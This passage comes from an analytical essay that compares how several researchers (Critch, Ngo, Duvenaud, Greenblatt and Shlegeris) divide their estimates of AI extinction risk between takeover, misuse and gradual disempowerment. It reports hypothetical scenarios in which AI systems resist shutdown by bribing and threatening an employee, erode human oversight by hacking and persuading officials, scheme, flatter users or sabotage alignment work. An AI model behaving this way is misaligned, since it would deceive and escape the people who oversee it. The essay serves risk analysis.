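P(extinction, given that early control succeeds) = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

So even if the first AGI systems obey the people who built them, Critch thinks the chance of extinction is about 77%. If a laboratory discovered a perfect method of control tomorrow, the 35 futures that would have ended in an early loss of control would instead face the risk of industrial dehumanization. If they fared like the rest, about 27 of them would still end in extinction, and the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. Preventing industrial dehumanization alone would lower it to 35%.

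The structural share fell from 63% to 59% between the two posts because Critch raised his estimate of the control risk and left the multipolar risk at 50 points. Those 50 points made up 59 to 67% of the futures that escaped a singleton in 2023 and 77% in 2024, but the 2023 range leaves out some extinction risk that he didn't assign to a path. With that risk included, his estimated chance of extinction after escaping a singleton was already 73 to 76% in 2023, so his view of what happens after early control succeeds had barely changed.

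He repeated the 85% a month later in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024). According to the episode's description, he expected humanity to avoid a self-improving superintelligence and then die out through industrial dehumanization. That was his most likely scenario, but a few weeks earlier he had given the faster path more than a third of the probability.

### People who accept replacement

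The 2021 stories rely on competition that nobody can escape. By 2024 Critch had added a role for what he calls *successionism*, the attitude of people who accept that machines will replace humanity and that this will mean human extinction within our lifetimes.

Critch lists several reasons people might accept the end of humanity or disregard the risk of it. Some care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about what happens to everyone else. Others focus on a short-term goal and ignore the consequences. Misanthropes may think humanity deserves to die out because of what it has done to the environment or to other cultures. Some would sacrifice humanity for a future of enhanced or artificial minds. Some regard AI systems as humanity's children and think children should take over from their parents, and some may come to love an AI companion more than their own species. People with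 different motives can still work on the same project, such as an automated mine built by a founder who wants to get rich and an engineer who thinks machines are morally superior.

Critch's main evidence is his conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thinks more than 1% of developers, perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Many told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. He also expects 1 to 10% of all humans to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from it until machines replace them too.

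This is weak evidence for a 50% chance of extinction. His colleagues are not a random sample of developers, and a gloomy remark over dinner doesn't show that someone plans to let other people starve. There is even less evidence for the range for the general population. But the argument doesn't depend on a majority, because if people who are willing to automate everything earn more than people who aren't, a small group can gain a large share of the economy without persuading anyone.

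Successionism also gives Critch a better answer to Christiano's objection. In 2021 Christiano asked how loyal machines could end up killing their owners. If some owners don't care whether humanity survives, even machines perfectly loyal to them could cause extinction. Research on obedience would not prevent that and might help those owners. But this answer makes the path look less purely structural. Knowingly running factories in a way that will kill people is close to what this text calls misuse, and Critch describes the process as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". He gives no separate figure for misuse, so the 50 points may include some of it.

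One reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on how to stop it, and AI could help with both. A slow process would give people time to agree, unlike a sudden takeover. Critch's 2021 story partly answers this, because people in it eventually agree, but only after they have come to depend on the factories. How much of the 50% is plausible depends heavily on how early people would notice the danger.

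Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, so that powerful companies have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He favours healthcare and has co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients, which gives him a personal stake in the argument. When a commenter asked how humans could keep such industries going once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce their wishes, Critch agreed that they couldn't. He thought humans would have to keep some of that power throughout, and his 15% for survival is his estimate of the chance that they will.

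### Which path gets the credit

That commenter, who works with scenarios of rapid extinction, also questioned the split, arguing that any AI powerful enough to run the whole economy would also lead to weapons that are hard to defend against. Industrial dehumanization would be real but redundant as a cause of extinction, because if humans had solved the control problem, someone would probably kill everyone with those weapons, on purpose or by accident, long before the farmland ran out.

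Critch replied that if humans lose control of an early AGI and die, he counts that as loss of control, even if the AGI kills them by building an economy that has no use for them. He considers the loss of control the main cause because, after that, people can no longer prevent the extinction. The 50 points cover only dehumanization without an earlier loss of control. The two figures can therefore be added without double counting. But because cases that fit both categories count as loss of control, a count of all futures in which machines take over industry and crowd people out would come to more than 50 points.

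Critch partly agreed about the speed of extinction. If all humans were dead by 2035, he would expect loss of control to be the cause. He saw no conflict with his multipolar path, which mostly ends in the 2040s. But this only deals with the years before 2035, and the commenter's point is stronger for the 2040s, when weapons would be more powerful and more people might have them. Critch's 50% for a slow economic process requires the world to get through ten or twenty years of such weapons without a fast catastrophe. He reduces this problem by counting armed conflict among the ways the process ends, but part of his 50% is then war, which other authors list separately.

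Readers also disagreed about the likelihood of the first path, early loss of control. One shared Critch's view that the slower, multipolar danger is at least as large, but gave both lower probabilities. He thought an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be fairly easy to prevent if people were frightened enough, and he expected that they would be. Another replied that the heads of the leading AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and were working towards one as fast as they could. If the second reader is right, humanity is less likely to survive long enough for industrial dehumanization to matter. Raising the early risk from 35% to 60% while leaving the later danger at 77% would reduce the multipolar path to about 31 percentage points and the structural share to about a third.

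### The 2025 taxonomy

In July 2025 Critch returned to the subject with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Their taxonomy has five headings but assigns no probabilities. They count a disaster as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and more died than they intended, much as a court can treat a bystander's death as murder.

In the story for institutions, robotics companies become able to mine, manufacture and defend themselves on their own, and their employees grow more loyal to them than to their countries. After a company strikes back at a foreign state without permission, its own government sends in troops, and similar fights break out elsewhere. One firm secretly develops a disease, along with a vaccine for its staff. When another company comes under attack, the firm releases the disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine. The negotiations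 fail and most people die. The case counts as intentional killing by an institution, even though the firm wanted to survive and rivalry was a major cause.

In the story about AI itself, a system that runs a social media service worries that people might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of an AGI company into handing over the company's code, and the two resulting AGIs announce that they control the internet. They win a world war with the help of humans who side with them. They keep the survivors entertained while building a robot economy that needs no people, then harvest the survivors as raw material. The ending closely resembles industrial dehumanization, but under Critch's 2024 rule it counts as loss of control, because humans lost the power to prevent it when the AGIs took over.

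For this reason his 35 and 50 points can't be carried over to the five headings. Starvation in a robot economy would count as unintentional killing, while an automated war between states over the last resources would count as killing by states. A successionist who set out to finish off humanity would come under individuals. His 50% estimate in 2024 could include all three. The taxonomy mentions *gradual disempowerment*, a closely related idea from a paper that appeared earlier in 2025, but only as related work.

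## Richard Ngo, 2023: takeover, some misuse and a third left unassigned

Critch put 50 points on failures of a world with many AI systems. Richard Ngo's split, which he posted as a comment under Christiano's in April 2023, has no category for them. Ngo worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and later as an in-house futurist at OpenAI. He gave 36% to "fine", 33% to "???" and 31% to doom, which includes the 24% he gave to takeover. He said he deliberately kept the sketch basic because he doesn't usually try to produce accurate credences for questions like this.

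### Three judgements and the missing arithmetic

Ngo explained three judgements but not how they combine. First, he was unsure whether people would solve alignment before AI took over the world. He thought solving alignment was somewhat easier, so he gave it a 60% chance of coming first and takeover 40%, assuming one of the two happens. He added that this might depend heavily on how companies deploy their systems. Second, he gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He didn't find the argument for any particular misuse disaster very strong, but he expected AI to be very good at things like designing weapons. Third, he gave a 33% chance that whatever happens won't fit his categories.

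His four figures follow if one starts with a hundred futures and sets the 33 aside first:

| Outcome | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fits none of his categories | 33% of 100 | 33.0 |
| Catastrophe through misuse | 10% of the remaining 67 | 6.7 |
| AI takes over first | 40% of the remaining 60.3 | 24.1 |
| People solve alignment first | 60% of the same 60.3 | 36.2 |

Misuse and takeover together come to 30.8%, which Ngo rounded to 31%. If he had meant 10% of all futures for misuse, takeover would be 23% and doom 33% rather than 31%, so this reconstruction is almost certainly right.

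Ngo assumes that the future turns out fine if people solve alignment first and misuse doesn't ruin it. Applying Critch's 77% chance of extinction after early control succeeds to Ngo's 36 good futures would turn about 28 of them into multipolar failures. Ngo's total would rise to about 59%, and nearly half of that would be structural.

Ngo expected many humans to live reasonably well in about half of the futures where AI takes over, so he put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20%. His total, like Christiano's, includes takeovers that people survive.

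### A world that takes effort to derail

Apart from the unassigned third, Ngo believed he differed from Christiano mainly in doubting existential risks other than takeover. He thought the world was "really robust" and that only active effort could derail it. Christiano put 24 percentage points outside takeover, while Ngo put about 7, all on misuse. Both misuse and takeover involve active effort, by people or by AI systems. An accidental war or an economy that slowly squeezes people out could happen without anyone trying to ruin the future, which probably explains why Ngo gave neither its own category.

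Ngo didn't say what makes the world robust. A natural argument is that people correct what hurts them. In an epidemic, governments close borders, laboratories look for a vaccine and frightened people stay at home, all without a global plan. Christiano replied that this robustness protects against extinction but not against "takeover or other failures", because those have no outer feedback loop to keep things on track. After a takeover, for instance, people who object can no longer do much about it. Ngo agreed with all of that.

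Ngo's agreement is hard to reconcile with his split. Christiano's "other failures" seem to include the permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that he had given 15 points. If Ngo accepts that the world isn't robust against those, his figures should account for them. He may have thought them unlikely for some other reason or left them in the unassigned third, but he didn't say.

In Critch's Production Web, by contrast, nobody tries to disrupt anything. An economy that recovers quickly from shocks may recover just as quickly from an attempt to slow its automation. Ngo's argument is therefore strong when applied to a single shock, such as a war or an engineered disease, but much weaker when applied to a harmful trend that makes many people rich.

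### Knightian uncertainty

Ngo called his 33% *Knightian uncertainty*. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from cases where nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Ngo uses the term for flaws or gaps in a person's model of the world that the person can't account for directly. One reader preferred the name "model error", since Ngo puts a number on something that many people regard as unquantifiable.

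Ngo's examples show how a careful forecaster can go wrong before assigning any probabilities. Someone two hundred years ago who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have listed every science they knew, added a few they could imagine, and still missed computer science. Someone a century ago might have asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years, but if everyone by then has merged with AI, neither yes nor no is a good answer. Ngo therefore recommends reporting three probabilities, for yes, for no, and for the question or the model being wrong. He would set the third by looking at the evidence behind the model, such as how long the forecaster has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made.

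Ngo admits that people, himself included, often report only two numbers and add the third to the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof. Quoting his p(doom) as 31% does the same, because it makes the other 69% look like safety, although he gave only 36% to things being fine.

The structural share depends on what the unassigned third contains. If one drops it, takeover makes up 78% of doom, misuse makes up 22%, and the structural share is zero. Rescaling the other 67 points to 100 leaves those shares alone but raises doom to 46%, which happens to be Christiano's total. If the third conceals structural catastrophes that Ngo didn't foresee, the result is quite different:

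| Part of the 33 points that is structural catastrophe | Total risk | Takeover share | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 78% | 0% |
| A quarter | 39% | 62% | 21% |
| Half | 47% | 51% | 35% |
| All | 64% | 38% | 52% |

The table is based on the assumption that the rest of the third turns out well. Ngo gave no reason to prefer one row over another, so his structural share is unknown and could be zero or higher.

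### Whether the remainder has to go somewhere

One objection is that people who must act can't leave a third of the probability unassigned. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two programmes. The first would cut takeover risk by a tenth, or 2.4 percentage points. The second would prevent a quarter of all structural catastrophes, so it would do more good if those account for more than about 9.6 points, or 29% of Ngo's unassigned third. A foundation that picks the first programme because it expects to prevent more catastrophes is assuming that the true figure is lower, even if it says it is uncertain.

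The objection is right about that, but the foundation only has to judge whether the probability is more plausibly above or below 29%. Ngo himself answers that Knightian uncertainty often makes little difference to decisions, because people can hardly act on possibilities that nobody can conceive of. He thinks the best strategy is usually the one that a person's actual models support. But he thinks people who believe this uncertainty is very large should put much more effort into preparing for the unexpected.

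This answer works for dangers nobody has imagined, but it doesn't justify leaving out structural failure, which Critch had described in detail, with several stories, two years earlier. Structural failure belongs under its own heading, even if its estimate is small.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, offers another way to handle the unassigned third. He rejects most of the case for imprecise credences, which replace a single probability with a range. He instead keeps the single probability and treats it as fragile, meaning that further investigation could change it a lot. He thinks many questions about the deep future are extremely hard but not hopeless, and that it is a grave mistake to guess at them while putting great effort into easier questions that matter less. On this view, the unassigned third would be the part of Ngo's split most worth studying.

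The unassigned third isn't necessarily reassuring. One reader of Ngo's essay argued that doubting a pessimistic model should lower one's estimate of the risk only if one has some other reason to expect a good outcome. Another said that unpredictability made him more worried, because people will struggle to align a system if they can't foresee when it will understand its own situation. Ngo has since rejected the idea that not knowing the probability of doom means everything will be fine.

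### Why his figures resemble Christiano's

Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, especially those for takeover and for people dying. He guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit credences are in this field. The way he built his own numbers makes that plausible, since a person who is unsure whether takeover or alignment will come first may well write down something near 40%, whatever their reasons, and deductions for misuse and surprises then lower it to about a quarter. Christiano replied that his own credences added little beyond putting a basic stance into numbers.

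The resemblance may also have more ordinary explanations. Ngo had just read Christiano's figures when he wrote his own, and he has said that he spent a few years looking for flaws in Christiano's worldview. Because the two have studied the same arguments for years, their estimates aren't independent. The resemblance is also only partial, since takeover makes up 78% of Ngo's probability of doom and 48% of Christiano's. That gap reflects their disagreement about how easily the world goes wrong without a takeover.

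### His views in 2025 and 2026

Ngo's later work pays far more attention to politics. In a talk he gave in 2024 and published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he describes two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which a few terrorists or companies gain the power to do enormous damage, and want central control. Others fear that power will be concentrated in a few people or AI systems, and want decentralisation. Ngo finds both fears reasonable but leans towards the second. He worries that the two camps will become as hostile as the main American parties, and he wants checks and balances more like those in a constitution than an agency's power to veto a product.

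He also thinks that measures against one danger can increase another. For example, governments may centralise control of AI to keep bioweapons away from terrorists, which would leave all the power in one place for an AI system to seize. On his 2023 figures, halving the misuse risk would lower the total risk by about 3.4 percentage points, but a rise of only 14% in the takeover risk, from 24.1 to 27.5 points, would cancel the gain.

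Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, interviewed Ngo after he had left OpenAI and published a book of short stories in December 2025. Ngo gave no new split there or in the 2025 talk. In the interview, he called p(doom) "pretty ill-defined". For example, people would disagree about whether someone who uploads their mind to a computer has died. He compared estimating p(doom) to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1500, and thought that understanding doom well enough to give its probability would be about half the work of preventing it.

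He would rather ask for the probability of a *normal* future, in which the next few decades bring less change than the last century did. He expects the world to become very strange, and finds it hard to say how likely that is to end well. He mentioned an 80% chance of things being "weird", but only to illustrate how someone might frame the problem. He also raised the possibility that nearly everyone falls as far behind the technological frontier as the poorest regions are today, and that their labour hardly matters to the world economy. Such a future would be hard to place under any of his 2023 headings except the question marks.

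Ngo now works independently on a theory that treats an intelligent agent as a *multi-agent system*, a mind made of parts with different goals that form alliances and come into conflict. The subject differs from multipolar failure, but he hopes to connect the two through ideas from sociology and politics.

When one of Hsu's colleagues asked for the most plausible doom scenario, Ngo described a bitter conflict inside the United States or China that leads people to deploy AI more and more widely in government. The systems gradually reduce human oversight by compromising computer security and persuading officials. Humanity may not lose control at any single moment, but policy increasingly pushes people out of the economy while copies of the AI systems consolidate power over important institutions. The AIs might then be kind but distrustful of humans, or enslave people to do the work that machines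 can't yet do. Ngo chose a domestic conflict because he considers the clash of interests between the two countries less fundamental than their internal divisions.

The story ends in takeover by many systems, so most of it would fall within his 24 points from 2023. The story also fits his claim that derailing the world takes active effort, since the AI systems work to sideline people. But a struggle between humans gives them the opportunity, so an author who sorts catastrophes by their first cause could call it structural.

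## David Duvenaud and others, 2025: gradual disempowerment as the larger risk

In the doom scenario that Ngo finds most plausible, AI systems work to push people out of government and the economy. Six researchers argued in January 2025 that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power. Kulveit announced their paper on an online forum in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (2025). They call the risk substantial but give no percentage.

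The percentages came from people who discussed the paper. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%. A reader gave about 40% to a group of outcomes that includes gradual disempowerment. Neither estimate is for gradual disempowerment alone.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether its models were aligned. He explained the argument at length in August 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

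"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. Factories had to pay workers because they needed their labor, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat them. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, owners and officials lose much of their reason to look after everyone else. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its operator asks.

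Duvenaud expects people to become unemployable. Economists often reply that there is always more work to do, and that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He accepts this in principle, but argues that an employer also has to supervise people, wait for them and correct their mistakes, which can cost more than their work is worth. He compares future workers to today's twelve-year-olds, whom businesses wouldn't want even at a dollar an hour. A hospital that let a human operate when a machine was safer would look reckless. Investors would also stop paying to educate people, who would then fall further behind.

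Duvenaud points out that Western governments have treated their citizens well for only two or three hundred years. He thinks they did so because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Citizens without jobs would live on state payments and would have to campaign for larger ones. He imagines 30 or 40% of the population having the time to do this all day. A government that tolerated this might collapse, and it would no longer lose useful workers by cracking down.

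Culture is the least familiar part, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing it. Beliefs that stop a group from surviving tend to disappear with the group. His example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. Once machines keep society running, a belief can spread even if it is ruinous for people. Machines will also produce more of the culture people consume, and they may develop ideas among themselves with no human audience.

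Losses of human influence in one area can speed up losses in others. Suppose automated companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, so ministers listen to them and relax the rules that protect human jobs. People left without work spend their days with AI companions, and fewer of them think human control is worth voting for. Nobody in this example is plotting anything. Critch's industrial dehumanization works similarly, but his account centres on industries that can sustain one another without people.

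### What Duvenaud's 70 to 80% contains

The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. By doom he meant that by 2100 the world has lost almost everything he values. People might still exist, but only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. Wiblin's written summary describes this as the destruction of much of what humanity values, which requires a smaller loss and refers to humanity's values rather than Duvenaud's own.

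The difference matters because his total depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care about growth and little else. Even if those beings were fairly interesting, he would still call the result "kind of doom", because he, his family and most of humanity would be gone. Wiblin asked how far the number would fall if Duvenaud thought a busy future full of such beings was good. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5 or 10%, his estimate for a single stable power that rules with mostly the wrong values.

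So between 60 and 75 percentage points of his p(doom) depend on a moral judgement. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but welcomed the machines could report a p(doom) of 5%.

The 5 to 10% is the closest he comes to a figure for takeover, but it is a poor match because the stable power could be an AI, a dictator or a well-meaning world government. An AI takeover could also leave many systems competing with one another, and that future would fall among the other 60 to 75 percentage points.

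Duvenaud thinks the most likely course of events combines both paths. Gradual disempowerment goes some way first, as armies automate and people lose their connection to the state. Then developers fail at alignment, or a coup or some strange new alliance takes over quickly. He thinks the slow phase makes the fast one possible. The paper's narrower point was that the slow phase alone could end in a similar loss of control.

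Attributing the whole 70 to 80% to gradual disempowerment would therefore be wrong. In an invented example, 75 futures in 100 are bad: 15 decline gradually throughout, 20 have a sudden takeover with no slow phase, and 40 begin gradually and end in a takeover. Gradual disempowerment's share of the bad futures is 15/75, or 20%, if the 40 count as takeover, and 55/75, or about 73%, if they count as gradual disempowerment because of how they began.

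Duvenaud told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control gets far too little investment and that gradual disempowerment is even more underfunded in relative terms, though he said progress on the gradual problem is much harder. This is a view about where extra effort would help, and he did not say that the gradual path is more probable.

Late in the interview, Wiblin asked whether society would find a reasonable balance between open AI models, which anyone can run and modify, and government control. Duvenaud doubted it, and said this was probably why his p(doom) was so high. He is very worried about biological weapons, but he also expects governments to use that threat to justify excessive control. His estimate would fall substantially if there were a way to give everyone an AI that served its user but refused to help with terrorism or other destructive seizures of power.

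Duvenaud thinks competition would force any party in power to weaken its own citizens. But a government that keeps the best AI for itself and gives everyone else a restricted version may just want to stay in power. Another author could classify some futures like this as AI-enabled human takeover.

### Which steps are history and which are economics

Economics gives the most support to the claim about jobs. Gains from trade guarantee that hiring a person would be profitable at some wage, but not that anyone could live on that wage. If a machine does the same work for less than the cost of feeding a human, the human can't earn a living by competing with it.

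But losing a wage doesn't disempower someone who owns shares. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, more AIs could easily be made, which could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

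Duvenaud answers mostly with historical examples. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to other people. He believes the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

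The analogy only partly supports his argument, because the aristocrats lost influence without dying out. Matthew Barnett used the same example to argue the opposite in a comment on Kulveit's forum post. He said people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and asked whether a gradual, peaceful decline of humanity might be good from an impartial point of view. One reply is that an aristocrat's grandchildren could find work in the new economy, but nobody's grandchildren will be able to find work if Duvenaud is right about jobs.

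His modern example has a similar gap. In 2025, an average person who expected AI to boom could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI because both were privately held. This shows how most people can miss out on new wealth. But other humans owned those companies, so the example is more evidence of growing inequality than of everyone being disempowered.

The claim about states also rests on history. Duvenaud uses North Korea to show how little control people can have over a government, even one that needs farmers and soldiers. Being needed therefore limits how badly people are treated but doesn't guarantee that they are treated well. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people. The closest present-day case Duvenaud can think of is Saudi Arabia, where most of the state's wealth comes from oil. He describes a class of royal relatives there who have comfortable make-work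 jobs but very little political freedom.

Duvenaud thinks powerlessness could lead to ruin once land or energy runs short. Before then, people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows. But when resources are scarce, an acre that supports one family could instead run millions of digital minds, and others might come to see the family's way of life as "criminally decadent". He doesn't think this is far-fetched, since people already defend property taxes for encouraging older owners to leave houses larger than they need.

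Duvenaud's estimate stops at 2100, so the speed of growth matters. He imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. To grow a thousandfold in 75 years, the economy would have to grow by a little under 10% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the present rate, it would grow only about ninefold, and the scarcity might come in a later century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and of Kasirzadeh's, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. A long pause in AI development would delay the scarcity further, although people could lose political power well before then.

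Wiblin doubted that machines would want the last of the Earth's surface when space has so much more energy and material, and he expected humans to have secured part of the planet by agreement. Duvenaud asked who could make that agreement on everyone's behalf. He compared humanity to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government could protect part of the jungle, but if the city grows one plot at a time, whoever lives next to the last trees has a strong reason to clear them.

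Duvenaud thinks people will probably lose influence over time, while AI makes lasting agreements easier to reach. People can shape those agreements if they are made early enough, but otherwise the machines may coordinate only after they have outcompeted humanity.

Duvenaud did not calculate his 70 to 80% estimate from this race. When he gave the number, he argued that every animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, so humanity could only keep what it values by doing something radically new. But such replacement normally takes far longer than 75 years, and no other species could foresee it and pass laws against it. If the comparison were exact, it would suggest a figure near 100%, so the reduction to 70 or 80% is his own judgement.

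He also noted that empires have always failed to lock in their values, and that even a human body, with all its control over its cells, gets cancer. Wiblin, by contrast, thought one group, or one negotiated settlement, would probably end up in charge, because political power has become more consolidated as travel and communication have improved. Duvenaud called his own intuitions on this question very weak and said nobody should take his answer very seriously. Yet 60 to 75 points of his estimate come from futures in which competition wins, so he must think competition is at least that likely to win.

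### The reader who gave 40%

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic thought the process it describes would more likely concentrate power in a few humans or in plainly misaligned AIs than disempower everybody. The critic expected that developers could prevent serious lying by their systems, that societies would not give AIs strong property rights before trusting them, and that nobody would see a reason to start a war that might destroy humanity. Owners and politicians could then see what their AIs were doing and change it.

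The critic was not certain of the first protection. They estimated about a 20% chance of *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims while working towards them, and about a 10% chance of serious deception without scheming.

One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but expected the second protection to weaken first. Laws might deny AIs rights while competition pushed companies to let AIs make the decisions. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes takeover more likely, which fits Duvenaud's mixed scenario.

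A second reader replied to the critic, giving about 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. They gave 20% to scheming and about 10% to a direct takeover once developers had taken precautions. The 20% matches the critic's figure, so the two estimates may not be independent.

The reader gave several reasons for the 40%. Good advice often changes nothing, the reader argued, citing tariffs and the slow response to climate change. AI companies keep racing although some of their leaders fear the result; the reader attributed a p(doom) of 25% to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An AI with no legal rights could still act through a person who lent it a bank account. The reader also thought people would love AI and might trade control for speed and comfort, as some junior programmers already do with coding assistants.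 Some forecasts give around a 25% chance of a war that kills more than a million people in the next few decades, and a race for AI could make such a war more likely.

The critic asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. That is a good question because the reader's examples are all failures, and a fair test would also count the times governments acted on a warning. The examples show that people can ignore a known danger for years, but not how often that leads to a permanent loss of power. They don't support an estimate of 40% over one of 15% or 70%.

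If the 40 and 10 points don't overlap and cover all the risk, 80% of the total lies outside direct takeover. But the 40 points combine a slow process that nobody intends with deliberate seizures of power, such as a general using obedient robots to abolish elections, so 80% is not the structural share. If half of the 40 points came from such seizures, the structural share would be 20/50, or 40%. Some of the remaining futures might not be existential catastrophes, since a country that loses its democracy can regain it.

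The comparison may also overstate the gradual path's share of the risk. The 10% for takeover allows for precautions, but the reader didn't say whether the 40% allows for similar efforts to protect democracy. If scheming, at 20%, always led to takeover, the share of the risk outside takeover would fall from 80% to 67% (40/60).

### Whether everyone could lose power at once

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* separates the outcomes that the 40% combines. It accepts that markets and cultural change could take power away from most people without anyone planning it. But it doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control too, since they would need to reach agreement with only a handful of rivals and would have every reason to do so. It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, even with alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as extreme power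 concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If "ten times less likely" compares it with those two dangers combined, and no other dangers are counted, its share of the total is one in 11, or about 9%. If it is ten times less likely than each of them, its share is one in 21, or about 5%. However, an unplanned slide into oligarchy also results from competition and incentives. Counting that slide as structural could raise the share a great deal, but the notes give no separate figure for it.

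*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents nearly the opposite view. It describes gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario if alignment succeeds and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and as one that humans are unlikely to survive for long. Like Critch's 77%, this claim is conditional, so a person can accept it and still expect takeover to be the larger danger. For example, someone who gave 80% to takeover and 90% to gradual disempowerment in the remaining futures would have a structural share of only about 18% (18 points out of 98).

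In the critical notes, the critic also tries to build the best possible case for the paper. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete, and their AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The systems flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People choose them because they are pleasant and give an advantage over others, then adopt beliefs that justify the choice. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The critic found this case more convincing than expected.

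This version relies on misalignment, though, so Christiano could place it near his own "going out with a whimper". It also requires the misalignment to stay moderate for years. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time, and the critic thinks they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Solving it would remove the cause of the slide, while sabotage would be a more familiar kind of takeover risk.

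The critic, like one of Critch's readers, expects a slow process to give people time to respond. Duvenaud is less confident, because early disempowerment can look like success. A turkey has evidence every day that the farmer is on its side, until the farmer kills it. Similarly, a politician who relies on AI advice may be governing better or losing control, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Better measurements could help settle this. Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn the vague claims into specific questions for forecasters. Even simple measures are hard to define. For example, the share of the economy's income that goes to humans would stop being useful if human-machine hybrids won the right to count as human.

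Duvenaud has also been working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, on language models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They can ask such a model to predict later newspaper headlines and compare its answers with what happened. If the method worked for slow political and economic changes, they could apply it to a current model and get some idea of how far to trust its forecasts for the coming decade.

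## Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, 2025 and 2026: takeover dominates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the technical AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects the danger from AI to come almost entirely from systems that don't obey their owners. In the online discussion of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued against their claim that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system obeys its owner. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, also sees takeover as the main threat to people's lives.

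Shlegeris gave his estimate in 2026, in comments under a survey of AI safety leaders, after a reader asked him how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. He put the chance of an AI takeover in that time at about 35%, and said takeover was the main reason he expected deaths on a huge scale. Greenblatt's figures are similar. In 2025 he put misaligned takeover at around 40% without giving a date, and in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said 35 or 40% by 2040.

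Neither has published a full split. Shlegeris was answering a question about extinction within ten years, so he could also believe that people will probably lose their influence slowly by 2080. Greenblatt has said more about the other paths. He wrote in 2025 that if no misaligned takeover happens, he doesn't expect humans to lose power to AIs, except to AIs that people choose as their successors. He agreed that such a loss could happen but thought it too unlikely to change how he talks about the risk, and he gave no number. If he meant 1 to 4 percentage points, next to his 40 for takeover, this path would make up 2 to 9% of the two combined.

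### A broad definition of takeover

The remainder is small partly because Greenblatt's definition of takeover is broad. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developer's intentions and not being controlled by any other group of humans. This excludes a president with an obedient robot army, as well as AIs that gain power by trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deals. For example, it wouldn't count as takeover if people knowingly built misaligned AIs that insisted on wages, and the AIs formed a cartel, kept their pay high and ended up owning nearly everything.

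But a takeover in his sense can be slow and bloodless. AIs could capture governments through careful plans that citizens would strongly oppose if they understood them, and many people could survive with some property. Ngo's story about AI systems that gradually sideline officials would count as a takeover, as would many of Duvenaud's mixed futures.

One reader objected that the other 60% may not be good either. This reader put extinction at 15 to 30% and thought about 90% of the remaining futures, or roughly 63 to 77% of all futures, would end in permanent disempowerment, with people alive but holding a tiny share of the resources. The reader thought it hardly matters whether AIs gain their wealth legitimately, since far more capable beings could make almost any process look legitimate. The reader thought a better test would be whether each person ends up with something like a star of their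 own.

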